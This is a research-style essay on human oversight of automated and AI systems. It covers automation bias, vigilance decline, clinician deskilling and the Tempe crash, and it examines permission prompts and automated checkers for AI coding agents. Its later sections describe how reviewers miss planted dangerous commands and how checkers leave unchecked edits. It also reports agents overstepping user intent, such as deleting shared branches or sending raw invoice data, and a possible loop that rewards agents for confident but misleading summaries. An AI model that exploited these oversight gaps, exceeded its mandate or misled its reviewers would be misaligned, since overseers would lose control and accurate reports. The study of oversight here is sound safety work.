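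Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three of these steps in a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. The steps significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") benefited more from the steps.

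Shaw and Nave found that people with a high need for cognition were already less affected by wrong answers, so a thinking-first step may give the most help to the people who need it least. An organisation that chooses a design based on reviewers' preferences may also pick the one that protects them least from wrong answers. The Spanish doctors, for example, rated their assistant highly for usefulness and satisfaction, though its effect on shared errors was still uncertain.

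The evidence for asking reviewers to give reasons is more indirect. Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Asking for a written reason may do this, but it probably works better if reviewers write it before seeing the AI's explanation, so they can't copy it.

### What the order costs

A step that makes people stick to their own answers can also make them stick to wrong ones. The reviewer in the earlier invented case decided first and got 886 of 1,000 decisions right. They switched to the AI's answer in 70% of the 180 cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 50% of the 80 cases where only they were right. Suppose the same reviewer, if shown the AI's answer at once, would accept it in 80% of the 180 cases and reject it in only 40% of the 80. Including the 720 cases where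 both were right, they would then make 720 + 144 + 32 = 896 correct decisions.

Thinking first would prevent 8 cases of over-reliance and add 18 cases of under-reliance. It would be worth doing only if the average prevented error did more than 2.25 times as much harm as the average added one. By the same calculation, thinking first looks better when the reviewer is more accurate than the AI, because there are then more cases where only the reviewer is right than cases where only the AI is right. Reviewers can be more accurate than the AI on cases routed to them for low AI confidence, as they were on the 280 sentences in the DeepMind fact-checking experiments.

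Fogliato and colleagues found a trade-off in *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They took no longer to do the task, which weakens the usual objection that thinking first takes too much time.

Everett and colleagues ran a trial of AI as a first and as a second opinion for physicians and found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between the two orders. This is compatible with the veterinary result. If the order mainly changes how readily people agree with the AI, it can prevent some errors and cause others without changing average accuracy much.

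People who commit to an answer can still change their minds when they see the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten trainee radiologists graded 223 breasts without AI and then again with it. They changed 9.7% of their grades, more often towards greater suspicion, and their sensitivity for findings that experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. This suggests that AI can still help after reviewers record their own judgement. Because all ten worked in the same order, the study doesn't show whether it helps more than it would if they saw its answer from the start.

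Recording a judgement first does not protect people from bad advice either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from a language model, and again after reading the model's reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved significantly, but specialists did not. When the right diagnosis was missing from the model's output, physicians often failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

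It is unsurprising that physicians don't improve when the list doesn't contain the correct diagnosis. The harm is in cases where a physician abandoned a correct diagnosis, and the main analysis of the model's effect grouped these with cases where nothing changed. A hospital that records judgements before and after the AI's answer should count abandoned correct diagnoses separately.

### The hazard nobody lists

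In all of the workflows above, the AI gives an answer that the reviewer can reject, but reviewers have a harder time noticing what the AI leaves out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer, and they spent less time looking at the cancer. A careful radiologist can at least search the whole mammogram, whereas engineers doing hazard analysis have no bounded image to search when they try to list every way a product could hurt someone before anyone uses it.

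Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that reading an AI's list of hazards first narrows the range of hazards an engineer will think of. The paper's example is a care robot for older people. Suppose a company gives a safety engineer one day to list the hazards of such a robot.

**If the AI goes first,** the engineer opens a table that it has drafted, with headings for the arm, wheels, battery, sensors and warning signal. The engineer spends most of the day checking the rows, correcting severity ratings and deleting duplicates. In the last hour the engineer looks for omissions, but the headings on the screen mostly bring to mind more component failures. The engineer also wonders whether a resident with dementia might hear the warning signal and not understand it. The table has a row for the signal failing, but none for a working signal being misunderstood. The AI has drawn on far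 more safety analyses than the engineer has read and did not list this problem, so the engineer leaves it out, and the finished table looks thorough.

**If the engineer goes first,** they have no headings to fill in, so they imagine the resident's day. In the morning, the resident grabs the robot's arm for support while getting out of bed, just as it moves away. In the afternoon, the resident hears the warning signal and walks towards it. At night, the parked robot blocks the way to the bathroom. After listing these hazards, the engineer gives the list to the AI and asks what is missing. The AI adds a battery fire during charging and a software update that starts while the robot is lifting someone.

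The second order also has a weakness, because an AI that reads a list organised around the resident may extend it along the same lines and overlook the technician who repairs the robot. To avoid this, the engineer can have the AI draft a separate list from the design documents, finish their own list before opening the AI's, and then combine the two.

### Siddique's model and its assumptions

Siddique turns this argument into formulas. Let H be the share of hazards the engineer would find alone and A the share the AI finds. If the AI goes first, the expected share found is

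A + (1 − A) × f × e × k × t × H

The engineer keeps everything the AI found and finds some of what it missed. Four factors between 0 and 1 reduce the engineer's contribution: f for the AI's framing of the problem, e for the effort left over after checking its list, k for the chance of keeping a hazard the AI didn't mention, and t for the time left after managers shorten the schedule. If the engineer goes first, the expected share is

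H + (1 − H) × c × (1 − r) × A

where c is the chance that the engineer accepts a good suggestion, and r is how far the engineer's list restricts the AI's search.

Siddique sets H at 0.85 and A at 0.65. The four factors are 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, while c is 0.7 and r is 0.3. These values give the following results for a product with 100 hazards.

| | AI first | Engineer first |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the first list | 65 | 85 |
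| Hazards added afterwards | 3 | 5 |
| Total found | 68 | 90 |

Working alone, the engineer would have found about 30 of the 35 hazards that the AI missed. After reading the AI's list, the engineer finds only 3 of them, and the team does worse than the engineer would have done without the AI.

Nobody measured these values in safety engineering. Siddique calls them illustrative and says that measuring them is the essential next step. To show that the values are plausible, the paper cites experiments on automation bias and studies of the AI's lists. In one of the studies of lists, 64% of a language model's responses contained something useful. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT identified. Neither study shows how reading the AI's output affects an engineer.

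The conclusion holds under some changes to the numbers but not others. With the same H and A, putting the AI first would match or beat the engineer alone if the engineer kept at least 67% of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. Multiplying Siddique's four factors gives 10%. The true figure could be above or below 67%, and an experiment comparing the two orders could show which. A better AI would also change the conclusion. Siddique states that the AI would have to find 74% of hazards for the AI-first order to match the engineer alone, but the paper's formula gives 84% with these values.

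Both formulas also count every hazard equally, apply no penalty for false ones, and assume that the engineer's misses are independent of the AI's. If the engineer and the AI tend to overlook the same hazards, both will miss them, whichever goes first. Siddique allows for this overlap only in a third arrangement, in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists. The 88% result for that arrangement also relies on three engineers, so it is not a fair comparison with the others.

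The most important assumption in Siddique's figures is that only the AI-first order has a shortened schedule, although Siddique describes this as a risk in both orders. Without any cut, the AI-first order finds 70 hazards and the engineer-first order finds 90. If managers cut the engineer's time by 40% in both, and the engineer's own share falls in proportion, the totals are 68 and 67 respectively. A company that has the engineer go first, but then cuts the engineer's time because the AI works quickly, could lose all the benefit of the change.

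## Keeping attention and skill over long use

Most experiments so far have lasted an hour or a few sessions, but a reviewer may do the same job for years. Attention can fall within minutes of starting a task but recovers with rest. Skill can fade over months when the AI does work a person used to do, and rest does not restore it.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators hunting for submarines missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth studied this with a blank dial whose pointer jumped forward once a second, and published his results in 1948. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time. Watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that, so most of the decline came within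 an hour, long before an ordinary shift would end. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

Detection does not fall over time in every job. In a trial published in 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for a fall in the reading of mammograms from about 1.2 million women in England. Two radiologists read each batch of images. For half the batches, the second radiologist worked in the opposite order, so that the two would be most tired on different women. This made no difference to the number of cancers they found, and detection did not fall as radiologists worked through a batch. The batches were short, and a radiologist has to examine and judge every image. Someone who monitors an AI has much less to do, so the job is more like watching Mackworth's dial.

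Rarity itself also makes people more likely to miss a target. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one. Both habits save time on the many pictures without a tool.

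Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. These six may also have tried harder because they knew the session was a test.

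Reliable automation rarely fails, so people miss its failures, especially when its reliability is steady. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants did several flight-simulation tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when it stayed constant.

People also miss things when they are searching for something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had added a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it, although many had looked straight at it. Telling a reviewer which danger to look for may therefore make other dangers harder to notice.

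### The Tempe accident

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In this example of the monitoring arrangement, software was driving the car and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

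The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On this trip, her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
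|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for a second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

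The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. They named the actual operator's distraction as the probable cause.

Although she was breaking a company rule against using phones, the NTSB described long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. It also found that the company had no effective measures against complacency. Managers rarely watched the video from inside the cars, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's video.

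About five months before the crash, the company cut the crew from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and a new tablet made this simple enough for the person at the wheel to do. But the second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the person at the wheel what the job was.

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's division disabled it during tests because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and its braking system avoided hitting her in 17. With that system disabled, the design relied most on a person's attention when it was most likely to lapse.

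### How many alerts are real

Uber's engineers held back the brakes because they were worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that wasn't there. When a danger is rare, most alerts can be false, as with the cancer flags in the earlier mammography example.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 events a month, of which 10 are dangerous. Its automated check has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate, so it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous events and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only one in 23 of these roughly 209 alerts is real. A reviewer who works 20 days a month sees about ten alerts a day and a real one roughly every other day. For half the alerts to be real at the same sensitivity, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%.

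In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so they ignored many real ones. The alarms in that experiment were true much more often than one time in 23. A professional would probably still open every alert, but might only glance at each one.

Suppose the reviewer recognises 70% of the real alerts, as the radiologists did with cancers during normal screening. The company then stops an average of 6.3 of the 10 dangerous events, even though the check it bought has 90% sensitivity.

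The obvious response is to raise the threshold so that the check flags only the more suspicious events. The table shows the possible effect, using invented rates for the higher threshold.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Alerts | 209 | 57 |
| Real alerts | 9 (one in 23) | 7 (one in 8) |
| Dangerous events with no alert | 1 | 3 |

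The reviewer now handles about a quarter as many alerts, but two additional dangerous events go unreviewed. To stop as many events as before, the reviewer would have to recognise 90% of the real alerts instead of 70%. That could happen, because the reviewer has more time for each alert and a larger share of them are real. The company can find out only by measuring what share of real alerts its reviewers recognise at each setting.

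It could also keep the lower threshold and run a second automated check on the flagged events. If the second check keeps 95% of the dangerous events and clears 80% of the harmless ones, the reviewer gets about 49 alerts, of which 8 or 9 are real. This works only if the two checks rarely make the same errors. The same arithmetic applies when people approve an AI agent's actions, and approval fatigue is one result.

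### Skill after months with AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, while AI marks possible growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after four Polish centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the months after it arrived, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95%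 interval 1.6 to 10.5). Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

The design was observational, although part of it was random. Once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The aided and unaided examinations from those months are therefore comparable. The main result, however, compares unaided examinations from before and after the AI arrived, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises other possible explanations, including a trend already under way, a different mix of patients and the season.

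These explanations are more plausible because, when the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either having the AI made detection worse even while it was switched on, or something else had also changed. However, the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

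They called the fall "a genuine change in behavior", which is more careful than calling it lost skill. A doctor used to having growths marked may search less actively without the marks, but still recognise an adenoma as well as ever. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used the AI, which fits this explanation. A habit of searching less might be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

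### The Norwegian follow-up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an effect of using AI lasts after doctors stop using it. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers removed it. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

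| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seem to have kept more than half of the gain afterwards, but their patients in the last phase were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make doctors more likely to find growths. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, almost none of the gain remained. Experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase.

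This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. That narrowly excludes a fall as large as the Polish one, but not a smaller fall that would still matter to patients. By the usual formula, detecting a change from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in each phase, and the trial had that many only with the two groups combined. Individual results also varied widely. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%.

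The two studies may both be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI has gone. But if a hospital's software suddenly failed, its doctors would be in a similar position to the Polish doctors, and any loss might not have had time to fade.

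Some AI users may even gain skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster than before, while those with low rates did not. That improvement may have come from three years of ordinary practice rather than from the AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but this was a retrospective comparison of only six doctors.

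### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though many seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next along the route and recognising that an instrument had failed.

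In this experiment, pilots' thinking deteriorated more than their manual skill, which was what Fitts had worried about. That is bad news for people who review AI, because their work is almost entirely following a situation and deciding what to do. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stay mentally involved while the automation flies may keep these thinking skills better. If so, reviewers who are on duty but not mentally involved could lose skill, and hours logged would be a poor measure of practice.

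### Remedies with measured effects

Short watches help people stay attentive, at least in the laboratory. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection did not decline. Detection also declined less when he told them straight away whether they had caught or missed each signal, but few safety jobs can offer such quick feedback.

Giving people the task back for a while can also help them monitor the automation later. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants took over an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards they caught more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored it. The benefit lasted for the rest of the session, but the experiment can't show whether it would last for months.

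In 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave people searching for rare targets short bursts of practice in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. People who had this practice missed fewer targets when they went back to searching for rare ones. Planting errors in real work can serve a similar purpose and also test the reviewers.

The measured effects of simulator practice depend on how predictable it is. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots on emergencies they had rehearsed many times. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the familiar order of a training session, but more slowly and less consistently when the emergencies surprised them. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots coped better with a new surprise after training on varied, unannounced problems than after predictable training. Both studies tested pilots in simulators,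 so they provide only indirect evidence that practice prevents real accidents.

### Remedies that people mostly recommend

**Shift limits and rotation.** After the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division cut the maximum time at the wheel from ten hours to four, with a compulsory break after two. The operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, so none of these limits would have made her stop. Mackworth's results suggest limiting watches to about half an hour, or rotating people between watching and more active work. But nobody has shown that half an hour is the right length for reviewing AI, and the English mammography trial suggests that session length may not matter for people who examine each case themselves.

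**Second operators and gaze alarms.** The company also went back to having two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and reports to a supervisor when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. This would probably have exposed the Tempe operator's behaviour earlier, since she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at one point, more than 20 minutes before the crash. The NTSB welcomed the changes but gave no figures for their effect on attention. A camera can track where someone is looking, but people can still miss what is in front of them, as the radiologists did when they looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it.

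In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Hospitals could likewise keep some cases free of AI, but this may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived (648, against 734 with it). If the fall in detection was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided work also leads to worse results when the AI is useful. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in about eight more patients per hundred while using the AI than before they had it.

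**Testing with the AI switched off.** Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring people's unaided performance at intervals and calculating its rate of change:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between them

If reviewers' unaided accuracy falls from 84% to 81% in six months, the drift is −0.5 percentage points a month. These measures were tried only in a computer simulation, so there is no evidence yet that testing unaided accuracy preserves anyone's skill. In the simulation, preventing all loss of skill was not enough to achieve complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The person's ability also needed a way to affect the joint result.

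Such tests need many cases. A hospital that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it. A doctor who did ten a week would take more than a year and a half to complete each set. The hospital could get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but the average might then hide one doctor's sharp decline.

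For work that leaves images or records behind, an organisation could train and test reviewers on old cases whose answers are known. It can choose how many cases contain a danger, give reviewers the right answer immediately, and let them practise without putting a patient at risk. But people who know they are being tested may search harder than usual, so old cases are better for checking whether reviewers can still do the work unaided than for checking whether they do it in routine work.

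## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent's mistake can do harm, such as wiping a database, before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only when someone acts on it. Developers therefore often use the approval arrangement, in which the agent stops before certain steps and a person allows or refuses them.

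At that moment, the person sees a permission prompt. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the prompt typically shows the command awaiting approval. The user can allow it, refuse it, or choose not to be prompted again for similar commands.

### One step and a whole plan

An action that looks harmless on its own can be harmful because of the steps that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would give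 the auditor the raw invoice rows, which the user had ruled out.

A plan shows how an agent's steps fit together but leaves out details. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that read "clean up old branches" would have looked fine because it didn't specify which copies the agent would delete.

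### What people do with the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents.

The high approval rate for commands doesn't show that people review them carelessly, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them closely enough to disagree, probably because plans come less often, are written in ordinary language, and concern something the user has an opinion about. It doesn't show that people catch dangers in plans, since someone may reject a plan simply because they want the program built differently.

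Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or told the program to stop asking before it ran shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when people have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably overrate their own care.

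Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring what users want from their past approvals. Someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may have been tired or in a hurry, so the clicks are poor evidence that they want the next action to run without a prompt.

### The planted commands

Anthropic tested reviewers directly by having a research vendor supply 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

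The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, a language model that judges commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start. Still, 5% is close to the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject, so testers at that stage may have barely been distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones.

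### What the person added

Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the checker allowed it, the two would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The checker alone stops 89.0%, so review by more than a thousand people adds about 0.6 percentage points.

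The testers' errors overlapped with the checker's, which explains some of this. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the checker allowed. They refused 6 (5.2%), compared with 137 (14.6%) of the 937 it blocked. The same features seem to have made a command look acceptable to both the checker and the testers. But even with independent errors, testers this inattentive would have raised the joint figure only to about 90.5%.

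The 5.2% figure comes from only six cases out of 116, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 11%. That interval treats every planted command as a separate case, but Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If most of the 116 were versions of the same few, the result applies to those few commands and is weak evidence about error overlap in general.

The 89.6% figure is also based on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a checker behind them. They might well relax further if they thought the checker would catch what they missed.

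### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made the checker the default for several of its paid plans. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and with results as far apart as 13.6% and 89%, there would still be a gap even if the test design had favoured the checker a good deal. But without the list of commands, nobody outside the company can judge whether those commands happened to suit the checker.

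The testers were also not guarding their own code, which may have made them less careful than usual, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. More importantly, a real user knows what they wanted, information that both the testers and the checker lacked. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its checker had allowed in real work and found that in most cases the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. An attentive user could correct that mistake better than a hired tester.

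The checker also does somewhat worse on real work. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it missed 17%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people do stop some dangerous actions.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands but been useless. A fair comparison needs false alarm rates for both the testers and the checker on the same harmless commands. In the earlier test, Anthropic's checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions.

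Two other experiments give a rough idea of how often people refuse legitimate actions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw a conventional prompt refused 8.3% of legitimate actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant, and those who reviewed each action separately refused 5.9% of the actions their task required. Bad requests were common in both experiments, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work. Still, neither result suggests that people make up for missing dangers by raising fewer false alarms.

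Yan's participants were much better than Anthropic's testers at stopping unwanted actions. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance nobody had asked for. They had only 18 decisions to make, 7 of them about unwanted actions, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers had one bad command hidden among many ordinary ones. Their 13.6% is therefore not a fixed limit on human ability, though coding agents actually do produce a long series of mostly harmless technical prompts.

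### The case for handing routine approvals to a checker

The argument for an automated checker is that few people seem to review every command carefully, though doing so would be a good safeguard. A user who clicks through 200 prompts loses time and gains very little protection, and switching the prompts off removes even that. A checker reviews every command equally closely, however many there are.

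Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to persuade it to approve a bad command. Its fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. The second stage reduces the share of harmless actions flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

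When the checker blocks something, the agent usually tries a safer route, so most false alarms lead to one retry and need no human attention. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. People can then focus on plans, where they already disagree often, and on the few changes that could do serious damage. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on).

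In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. But a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain the gap.

A checker can't stop actions it doesn't check. Anthropic's system lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check, on the grounds that developers can review the edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested the system on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed far more than Anthropic had reported, largely because of those unchecked edits. Across 253 actions that changed something, the miss rate was 81.0%. Ambiguous tasks are a hard test, so this rate shouldn't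 be expected in ordinary use, but it shows that a checker's score depends on which actions are counted.

Removing harmless prompts may also improve people's attention less than hoped. For a second group of Yan's participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, for people to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than those who saw all 18. But they spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so the experiment could not test whether fewer prompts help over a working day.

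### The case for redesigning the reviewer's job

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes poor human supervision of agents to how companies design and deploy them. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. To supervise well, they would have to follow the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions, but this information arrives faster than anyone can read it. So they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming that code is right because it passed its tests.

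According to one paper, people who routinely approve an AI agent's actions become less able to evaluate them over time, because they lose track of the work and get less practice at the underlying task. Researchers in colonoscopy and aviation worry about the same loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, which arises when companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If tired people approve summaries that sound confident and are easy to skim, training will favour agents that write them, and people will become even less careful. They present this loop as a possibility and give no evidence that it has happened.

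They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent needs authorisation for actions in the middle of a plan already running. They argue that better explanations won't be enough either, because people rarely read them in detail and no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

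The paper proposes remedies for the software and the organisation around it. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so the support for each remedy comes from other sources.

| Proposal | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view, or state what an approval assumes, before a high-stakes step | Thinking-first steps reduced over-reliance in an experiment on AI advice, not on agents |
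| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work, then shows all its changes together | No measured effect given |
| Role separation | The person who approves doesn't benefit from the approval | No measured effect given |
| Breaks and rotation | Nobody reviews for long stretches | Laboratory studies of watch-keeping |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence as stakes rise | Managers can spot people who have stopped reviewing | New in the paper and untested |

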